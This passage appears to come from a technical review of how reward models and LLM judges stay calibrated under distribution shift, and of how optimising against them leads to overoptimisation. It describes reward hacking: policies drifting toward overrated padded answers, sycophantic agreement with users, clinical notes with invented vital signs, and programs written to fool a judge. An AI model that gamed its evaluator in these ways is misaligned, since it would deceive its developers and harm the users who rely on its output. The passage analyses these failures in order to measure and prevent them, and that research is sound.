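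Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and the later data come from the same distribution, and many calibration tests are set up that way. For example, *WildReward* (2026) fits Platt scaling to a reward model's score differences on half of a dataset from RM-Bench and reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. This is a good result for that dataset, but the test involves no distribution shift. Earlier results for classifiers give reason for caution, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under shift.

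### Which uses need the probabilities?

Best-of-N needs only the order. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, write the effect of best-of-N on an answer's probability as

new probability = N · C^(N−1) · old probability

where C is the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that score lower. (The formula assumes that the policy has very many possible answers and that no two scores tie.) A story that outscores 90% of the alternatives becomes 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, times as likely under best-of-4, whether its score is 0.9 or 0.5. Balashankar and colleagues call C the "calibrated reward", but it is a percentile and not a probability of being good.

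Reinforcement learning is sensitive to some errors in a judge's scores but not others. Some algorithms sample a group of answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each. Two plans scored 0.9 and 0.6 then count as +0.15 and −0.15, as do two plans scored 0.5 and 0.2. An error that raises every score by the same amount therefore cancels out, but one that shrinks the differences between scores weakens the training signal.

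Deciding how many answers to sample does require probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, calculate the number needed for at least one success with probability C as

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

Let C now be the target probability of at least one success. If C is 99%, a predicted success probability p of 0.9 per attempt requires 2 attempts, and a p of 0.6 requires 6. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, the chance of at least one success is only about 75% in both cases.

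Park and colleagues tested this with a process reward model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A small policy, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 22.6% of them in one attempt, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 attempts raised this to 47.6%, so the reward model's ranking was useful. But when its scores were used to set the number of attempts, the policy made only about one per problem, and accuracy fell back to 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, the policy reached 46.2% using 64% of the attempts.

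The scores were worse on AIME, a harder competition. For solutions by one policy, the calibration error was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on AIME. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which policy continues the solution, information the evaluator does not receive.

Temperature scaling and similar calibration methods fitted on MATH problems typically failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead used 500 MATH problems to fine-tune a small part of the evaluator for each policy, which reduced the error on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the six policies solved between 0.4% and 14% of AIME problems in one attempt. For most of them, predicting failure every time would have given a similarly low error.

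An easy benchmark can also make an overconfident judge look calibrated. A judge that always reports 90% confidence is calibrated on pairs where it is right 90% of the time, but has a calibration error of 0.3 on pairs where it is right 60% of the time. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the stated confidence of a judge with 8 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench but 0.263 on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs. They trained a simple probe to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activations. The probe cut the error on JudgeBench to 0.135 but raised it to 0.190 on RewardBench, where its estimates were too low.

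### The cross-domain audit

Afrin and Shihab's audit is the most systematic test of recalibration maps under domain shift. They ask whether a developer can predict that a map will fail in a new domain from the accuracy gap, which is the difference in the share of correct answers between the old and new domains.

They first prove what the gap can show. Write A for the share of correct answers in a domain and M for the average recalibrated score. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in M, but they still add to the calibration error, so

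calibration error ≥ |A − M|

If the average score was right in the old domain, it follows that

error in new domain ≥ |A_new − A_old| − |M_new − M_old|

Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 45% while the average score falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The error in the new domain is then at least 0.20, which is the 0.30 fall in accuracy minus the 0.10 fall in average score. If the average score had also fallen to 0.45, the bound would be zero, so it would not establish whether there was any error.

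Two domains can also have the same gap but different calibration errors. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often. In one domain, 25% and 75% of those answers are correct, respectively, so the calibration error is 0. In another, the shares are reversed, so every score is off by 0.5. Overall accuracy is 50% in both. The reversal also puts the ranking in the wrong order, but milder miscalibration can leave it intact. If 45% and 55% of the answers are correct, accuracy is still 50% and the ranking is right, but both scores are off by 0.2.

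Their result that the probabilities can't be repaired without labels also has a short proof. Suppose every answer in a domain looks the same to the evaluator, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Without labels, any method must output the same probability in both cases. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 either way.

Thirteen judges scored the correctness of short answers in eight domains of 40 items each, including arithmetic word problems, reading comprehension, summaries and code. In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a map on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. The other 16 items in the new domain were available as extra labels. Eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters accounted for 448 transfers, four with 7 to 9 billion for 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a second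 small model brought the total to 1,176.

The eight smaller judges were poor even before the maps were applied. Their average AUROC was 0.61 and average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. The table shows how the maps changed the Brier score in the main 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which a map made the score worse.

| Map | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
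|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab highlight the contrast between a harm rate of 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted in the old domain and 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 new labels. Those two results differ in both the scaling method and the labels. New labels made a large difference to Platt scaling, but temperature scaling had a harm rate of only 0.13 without them, and the confidence intervals for 0.13 and 0.09 overlap almost completely. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its offset reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain. In about a fifth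 of the fits, its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability.

Even the best map only lowered the average Brier score to about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Much of the gain may therefore have come from pulling overconfident scores towards the middle.

The accuracy gap was a weak predictor of how Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 on the second model's answers. It would have appeared to be 0.44 if Afrin and Shihab had used the same labels to calculate the gap and the test results. The judge's error on the 16 extra items predicted its error after recalibration more consistently.

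They also turned the lower bound into a certificate that rejects a map only when its error must exceed a chosen tolerance. To allow for chance, the certificate subtracts a margin that depends on the number of labels. With 16 labels from each domain, the margin is about 2.7, and since an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, the certificate can never reject a map. With 1,024 labels from each, the margin is still about 0.33, and in simulations based on the real scores the certificate detected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10. A developer with 16 labels would do better to use them to fit a map.

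Platt scaling fitted in another domain helped stronger judges less. Among judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. It also worsened it on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best raw scores, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain never did. The Claude result covers one judge and 56 small transfers, but it suggests that scaling fitted in another domain can damage probabilities that were reasonable to start with.

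Better probabilities did not guarantee better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who recalibrates a judge therefore has to recheck the acceptance threshold.

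The audit differs from open-ended work because the judges saw a reference answer and the prompt cut each candidate answer to 300 characters. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so single results are very noisy, and the 448 main transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. Labels for the summaries came largely from word overlap and a small language model. The proofs do not depend on these details, but the harm rates could be quite different for a judge of long reports.

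### Importance weighting

If the shift is purely covariate, a developer without new labels can reweight the old ones. This method, *importance weighting*, multiplies the loss on each old example x by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common such an input is in the new data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses these weights to fit calibration maps. With exact weights, the weighted average loss on the old data equals the expected loss on the new data, so the best map for one is also the best map for the other.

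Weighting can leave very little usable data. Suppose 100 old labels cover 80 machine-learning plans and 20 clinical ones, and the new mix is 40% machine learning and 60% clinical. The weights are 0.5 and 3, and the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 50. If only one of the 100 old plans were clinical, its weight would be 60 and the effective sample size would be about 3. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes this as a general drawback of weighting, which can reduce bias but greatly increase variance.

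For text, the developer also has to estimate the weights. *Mandoline* (2021) identifies two obstacles: such ratios are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data, and the new data may include kinds of input that the old data lack, which is called *support shift*. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory avoids these problems by assuming that the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

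Afrin and Shihab encountered support shift on real domains. In their first test, on simulated data with enough overlap, weighting lowered the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as exact weights did. On the real domains, the score was 0.362 with or without weights. A classifier could distinguish questions from two domains almost perfectly, so no old question resembled the new ones more than the others did, and the weights were nearly equal. They compared questions by their words and word pairs, and a representation that captures meaning might find more overlap.

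### New and changing policies

A change of policy can worsen calibration even when the tasks stay the same. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that reads the first steps of a coding agent's run and estimates whether the run will succeed or fail. A developer can save money by stopping a run once the estimated probability of either outcome reaches 0.95. Cao used about 5,000 runs by ten agents on the same 500 software tasks and tested the predictor on agents absent from its training data.

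Cao found no general breakdown in calibration. When one predictor was applied to two unseen agents, their calibration gaps typically differed by 0.02 for predicted success and 0.04 for predicted failure, after correcting for the agents' different success rates. But two errors persisted through every check on the first benchmark. The predictor overestimated success by about 0.14 for GPT-5 mini and failure by about 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.6. The second error would lead a developer to stop too many runs that were going to succeed. An average over all ten agents would have hidden both errors. Neither reappeared on a second benchmark, but the predictor was never confident enough there to stop any GPT-5 mini run as a success, so the check was inconclusive for that agent.

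The policy changes continuously during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured an evaluator's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout a training run, and they believe they are the first to do so. Their evaluator is a 27-billion-parameter language model that they converted to choose between listed options. It reads a mathematics problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options, then applied Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models. The fitted slope is close to 1 and the offset is −0.556, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.36. They then froze the scaling and trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps.

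For comparison, they ran the same training with an ordinary judge built on the same base model. It used the same prompt and recalibration procedure, but its score came from the probabilities the base model assigned to the option letters. Each run produced 25,600 answers, which they checked against the answer key.

| Measured on the policy's own answers | Converted evaluator | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
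| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

The two evaluators ranked answers almost equally well, but one had about half the calibration error of the other. The better-calibrated evaluator's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. This was a fairly mild test, since 100 steps is a short run and the policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose by less than five points.

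It is unclear whether the better calibration helped the policy. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the converted evaluator, to 75.5% with the ordinary judge, and to 76.9% with the answer key. The 1.3-point difference between the two evaluators is within the noise of a single run. A small effect would make sense, because the training algorithm subtracts each group's average score. The eight answers in a group were also all right or all wrong 57% of the time, so neither evaluator had anything useful to rank in those groups.

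The frozen map reduced the converted evaluator's calibration error in four other domains: general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. The same procedure increased the ordinary judge's calibration error in all four, including from 0.20 to 0.30 on instruction following. The converted evaluator was still overconfident about code, where only 74% of answers with raw scores above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the map on 100 labelled code answers reduced its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

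These results come from one training run per reward, with a policy much smaller than the evaluator. All the training was in mathematics, where every final answer can be checked, and the study did not include tests on answers whose quality is a matter of judgment. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the comparisons themselves, and they work for FuturixAI, the company that built the converted evaluator.

Calibration also weakened within mathematics when the problems got harder. In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The evaluator still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it predicted an average success probability of 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. The calibration map had been fitted on solutions of mixed difficulty, and its offset was too small for a set with so few correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest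 refitting the map on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not tested this.

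## Why does training against an evaluator create its own shift?

In most of the tests so far, what the evaluator scored changed because another model wrote the answers or the prompts came from a new field. When a policy trains against an evaluator, the evaluator's own scores cause the change, because training makes the policy write high-scoring answers more often. The highest-scoring answers include a disproportionate number that the evaluator overrates.

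Each score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. If a policy writes eight research plans for one goal, the top-scoring plan may have won because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so training makes plans like the winner more likely either way. The next batch then contains more such plans, and a frozen evaluator repeats its error on them. Best-of-N applies the same selection in a single step.

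For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the end point has a known formula. If training continued until the penalised reward could rise no further, the policy would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores 0.2 higher than another gains on it by a factor of exp(0.2/β). That is about 7 when β is 0.1 and about 55 when β is 0.05, whether or not the answer deserves the higher score.

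### One rare, overrated answer

Suppose 90% of a policy's plans are ordinary, with a quality of 0.5, and 9.9% are good, with a quality of 0.8. The evaluator scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% are padded plans with a quality of 0.1, which the evaluator scores at 1. The evaluator's average error is only 0.0009, and a developer who checked 100 of the policy's plans by hand would have a 90% chance of seeing no padded plans.

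| Plans sampled (N) | Chance that a padded plan wins | Average score of winner | Average quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Up to about 32 samples, selection mostly finds good plans, and score and quality rise together. Beyond that, the score keeps rising, but nearly every batch already contains a good plan, so extra samples mainly add chances for a padded plan to appear and be selected.

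As the penalty weakens, reinforcement learning produces the same pattern. By the formula above, padded plans make up 5% of the trained policy's output when β is 0.1, 35% when it is 0.05, and more than 99% when it is 0.02.

### From small errors to large regret

*Regret* is the quality a developer loses by optimising against the evaluator instead of the true measure. With 1,024 samples, a perfect judge would almost always find a plan of quality 0.8. The plans the learned evaluator picks have an average quality of 0.35, so the regret is 0.45, about 500 times the evaluator's average error.

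*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) gives the general result that even if a learned reward function has low error on its training data, optimising it is not guaranteed to produce a good policy. This is known as *error-regret mismatch*.

A bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, makes the role of the shift explicit:

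|average error on new answers| ≤ C · √(mean squared error on training data)

C is the square root of the average of (p_new / p_train)² over the training data, where p_new and p_train are an answer's probabilities under the new policy and in the training data. Before any optimisation, C is 1. In the example with 1,024 samples, padded plans have become 641 times as common, which makes C about 20. The root mean squared error on the original plans is 0.028, so the bound is 0.58. The actual error is also 0.58. The two match because padded plans account for almost all of C and are the only plans that the evaluator gets wrong. Usually the bound is looser, so a large C means only that the error may be large. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for new prompts and a factor for new answers. A policy that trains on unfamiliar prompts can therefore face both shifts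 at once.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested the case of rare, overrated answers with a language model. The model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before optimisation, it chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. They told the judge to reward agreement with the user. They did not run any training, but calculated from the formula for its end point that optimising against this judge with β at 0.25 would raise the error rate to 37.7%.

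Correcting the judge's scores on 256 labelled answers from the original policy still left the error rate after optimisation above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct, and the judge's scores on correct answers did little harm.

They also trained a policy to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Only 1.6% of the original policy's notes contained three or more invented signs. They had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from that policy, then trained against the revised judge. Completeness scores rose, but the share of notes with three or more invented signs reached 19.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for physicians, scored quality at 0.563, down from 0.651.

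Accuracy on a test set captures only part of this risk. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the others as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The most informative test pairs compared top-ranked answers with middling ones for PPO, and middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further into the range of high scores, where ordinary test sets have few examples.

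*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives outputs nearly equal scores. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can improve the policy faster, at least until its errors outweigh that advantage.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of human judgments, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold model*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the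 gold model.

The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term describes the initial improvement, and the second describes the damage from overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, where the divergence is 4. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching that peak would mean choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4.

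Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the result of their new experiment with N up to 60,000. That prediction supports the formula much more strongly than a good fit to existing data would. Larger proxies reached higher peaks and lost less afterwards. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

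Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. A divergence of 10 is therefore extreme for best-of-N but may be modest for reinforcement learning, so a safe limit for one method does not carry over to the other.

They attribute the shortfall to two main causes. One is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

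expected quality above average = (score above average) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the evaluator's error have equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. But under this formula a higher score always implies higher expected quality, so it can't explain why quality declines as the score rises. One proposed explanation is that some answers fall outside the reward model's training data, where shortcuts such as favouring length stop working.

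The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may also have shared weaknesses that these experiments could not reveal. Gao and colleagues note this possible correlation between reward models, and that their set-up leaves out any gap between human labels and what people want.

### What the KL penalty achieves

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the same gold reward as without it. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the run early would have. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, a developer can do as well by saving versions throughout training and choosing one from before the decline, as Goel and colleagues did with the version from step 100.

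Whether a penalty for diverging from the starting policy can protect against an evaluator's errors depends on how extreme those errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting policy, because moving a little probability to a hugely overrated answer adds little divergence but much reward. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors. That is reassuring about those models, but the light-tailed result does not cover an evaluator whose errors grow as the policy moves away from the evaluator's training data.

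How far a policy has moved is also a crude guide to whether the evaluator still works, because a small move can produce answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data and a large one may not. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to the kinds of answers in the reward model's training data. With this restriction, the gold reward kept rising at distances where the KL penalty had already failed.

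Evidence also suggests that the shift itself causes some of the damage. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on its old labels, using importance weights to match the current policy. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels, which would be hard to explain if the shift were harmless.

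Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the constraint on this movement was loose, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relation to the quality of the policy.

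### How much gain the labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the attainable gain grows as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the *divergence budget*, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows.

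The law comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible answers, whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them suitable. This overlap parameter determines how useful comparisons are across prompts. When p is 1, every answer in the data is a candidate for every prompt. The comparisons are chosen without knowing in advance how good the answers are or which ones will suit a later prompt. The proof of the upper limit has two parts.

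The first part concerns the budget. A starting policy that knows nothing about quality gets average answers, and information theory limits how far an average can move when the policy changes by a divergence of at most K. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

The second part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The best that any policy can do is to find the highest-quality answer that both appears in the data and suits the prompt. There are at most about 2pM candidates, and the best of m normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The exact limit is

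gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the ceiling. Noise in the labels cannot raise it.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They use the whole labelling budget to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. The policy then takes a random group of about e^K suitable answers from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. When M and K are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

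Because of the logarithm, additional labels raise the ceiling slowly. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises log M by half, from 9.2 to 13.8. If p is 1 and K does not bind, the ceiling rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. (The exact limit, with its 1 + 2M, gives 21%.) If p is 0.01, the same increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by 37%, but the ceiling starts at 3.3σ instead of 4.5σ.

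If K is the limiting factor, extra labels do not increase the maximum possible gain. Choosing the best of 400 answers produces a divergence of about 5, which limits the gain to 3.2σ even with perfect information. More labels could still help in practice, because real reward models make far from ideal use of their data.

The law also suggests that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so a developer with a hundred times as many labels could sample about a hundred times as many answers before reaching the limit of the data.

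To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from real chatbot users. About a third involved coding and 7% creative writing. They trained each proxy size on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-N reached at any N.

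For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. With noise-free labels, the √(log M) line explained at least 97% of the variation for every proxy size. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. Results were similar when the formula for the end point of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N.

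The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It supports √(log M) less strongly, because log M and √(log M) have nearly the same shape over this range of M. Log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

Every prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000. The fit therefore describes the effect of adding comparisons and prompts together, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. Each data point is the peak over all values of N, so the fit tests the part of the law about data but not the part about the budget. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy or collect any human labels.

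### An exchange rate for best-of-N

The law limits what any evaluator could achieve with a given amount of data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ask what a particular evaluator achieves with a given number of samples. In their model, each answer has a true quality G and a judge's score P, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation ρ. If the judge picks the best of N answers,

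expected quality of the winner = ρ · E[highest of N scores]

The proof splits quality into a part that the score reveals and a part that it does not:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

Z is independent of the scores, and the judge selects only by score, so the winner's Z is still 0 on average and only the first part contributes to its average quality. The correlation therefore determines how much average quality changes as more samples are drawn.

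The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gains an average of 0.88 standard deviations by choosing among 16 answers. A perfect judge gains about as much from three answers (0.85) and more from four (1.03).

For large N, the proposition implies that the imperfect judge needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect judge with N. Reddy M and Karmakar found that this approximation is far too high at practical sizes. When ρ is 0.5, it gives 4⁴ = 256 answers to match a perfect judge with four, but the actual number is about 32. Across the cases they tested, the approximation was too high by a factor of 8 to 24. Solving the original equation for the number of answers was accurate to within 3.4%.

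The more serious failure came when scores were not normally distributed. The test, with predictions and pass marks written down in advance, used learned judges to score short programs in an artificial language with about 10 billion possible programs. Running a program reveals its true quality. A weak judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality was predicted to obtain about half of what a perfect judge did. With 4,096 samples, it obtained 32% and fell short of the prediction on 76% of the tasks. The judge had learned surface features of programs, and selection favored programs where those features were misleading.

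With real language models, the error went the other way. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Python programs without running them, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results. Yet when it chose among 32 programs, it obtained 74% of a perfect judge's reward. This figure compares total rewards, not gains over an average program, and when many of the candidates already work, even random choice gets a large share of the maximum. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Reddy M and Karmakar's view that the judge ranked the top programs well.

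Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so their repair estimates the correlation from ranks. It then simulates pairs of scores and qualities with that correlation, and gives the simulated qualities the same distribution as the real test results. (The link between the two sets of ranks is called a *copula*.) For the Python judge, this predicted the share of the perfect judge's reward with a median error of 4 percentage points over 21 problems, compared with 79 points using the ordinary correlation. Some of that improvement probably comes from using the real distribution of test results, which takes account of how good an average program is. On the artificial language, the median error was still 14 points, and the repair was not significantly better than the original formula. The simulation assumes that the judge's errors follow a regular pattern across the ranks. This assumption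 fails when a particular kind of program fools the judge.

Like the formula for noise, the exchange rate predicts slower improvement but never a decline. Reddy M and Karmakar observed both. In a small artificial language, the programs a weak judge chose improved up to about 512 samples and then got worse. Results also rose and then declined in their reinforcement learning runs with a frozen reward model. In the larger language, a weak judge's choices stopped improving after 256 samples. A stronger judge, with a correlation of 0.77, was still making better choices at 4,096 samples, although its share of the perfect judge's reward had dropped to 59%.

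Stronger language models also held up better as judges. As the number of Python code samples rose from 2 to 32, Haiku's share of the maximum fell from 84% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. These were fairly easy problems with few samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about harder tasks or heavier optimisation.

Large errors appeared even in programs that were not written to deceive the judge. When the researchers searched 32 ordinary samples per problem for the program that Haiku overrated most, Haiku's score exceeded the test result by 0.53 on average. Programs written on request to mislead the judge were mostly correct, and the judge underrated them by 0.21 on average. The 0.53 is a worst case, since finding those programs required the test results, but it shows how much scoring error selection could find among ordinary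 samples.

Recalibration did not remove these errors. A map from Haiku's scores to test results, fitted on half the problems, reduced the average scoring error on the other half by 30%. The map preserved the order of the scores, so Haiku's choices did not change. Because Haiku underrated most programs, the map raised all the scores, which widened the gap between score and test result on the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76.

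## Do rubrics and stronger judges hold up during training on open-ended tasks?

The gold-model experiments used reward models that give each answer one overall score. A rubric breaks that score into separate questions, and a stronger judge should answer each question more accurately, so either change might leave a policy fewer errors to exploit. Three 2026 studies tested this in training on medical and science questions and written instructions.

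### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn at home, and the rubric has four weighted criteria. The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight goes to answers that avoid the fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 4 | present | 4 |
| Names the signs that call for a doctor | 3 | absent | 0 |
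| Uses plain language | 1 | present | 1 |
| Recommends ice or butter (fault) | 2 | absent | 2 |

The reward is the credit earned divided by the total weight, here 7/10 = 0.7. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compute rewards this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a variant that gives no credit for avoiding a fault, subtracts the weight of any fault committed, and divides by the total of the positive weights only. Under this variant, the same answer earns 5/8 = 0.625.

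The choice between the two formulas makes no difference under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in all three studies. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any constant a formula adds to the rewards and any factor it multiplies them by. If the rubric's only criterion is that the final answer is correct, both formulas reduce to an ordinary check against an answer key.

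The reward in the example can be wrong because of a judge error or a gap in the rubric. If the answer ends with "see a doctor if you are worried" and the judge wrongly accepts this as naming the signs, the reward rises to 1.0. If the answer instead adds the false claim that a blistered burn cannot become infected, the reward stays at 0.7 because no criterion covers the claim. A perfect judge would give the same reward.

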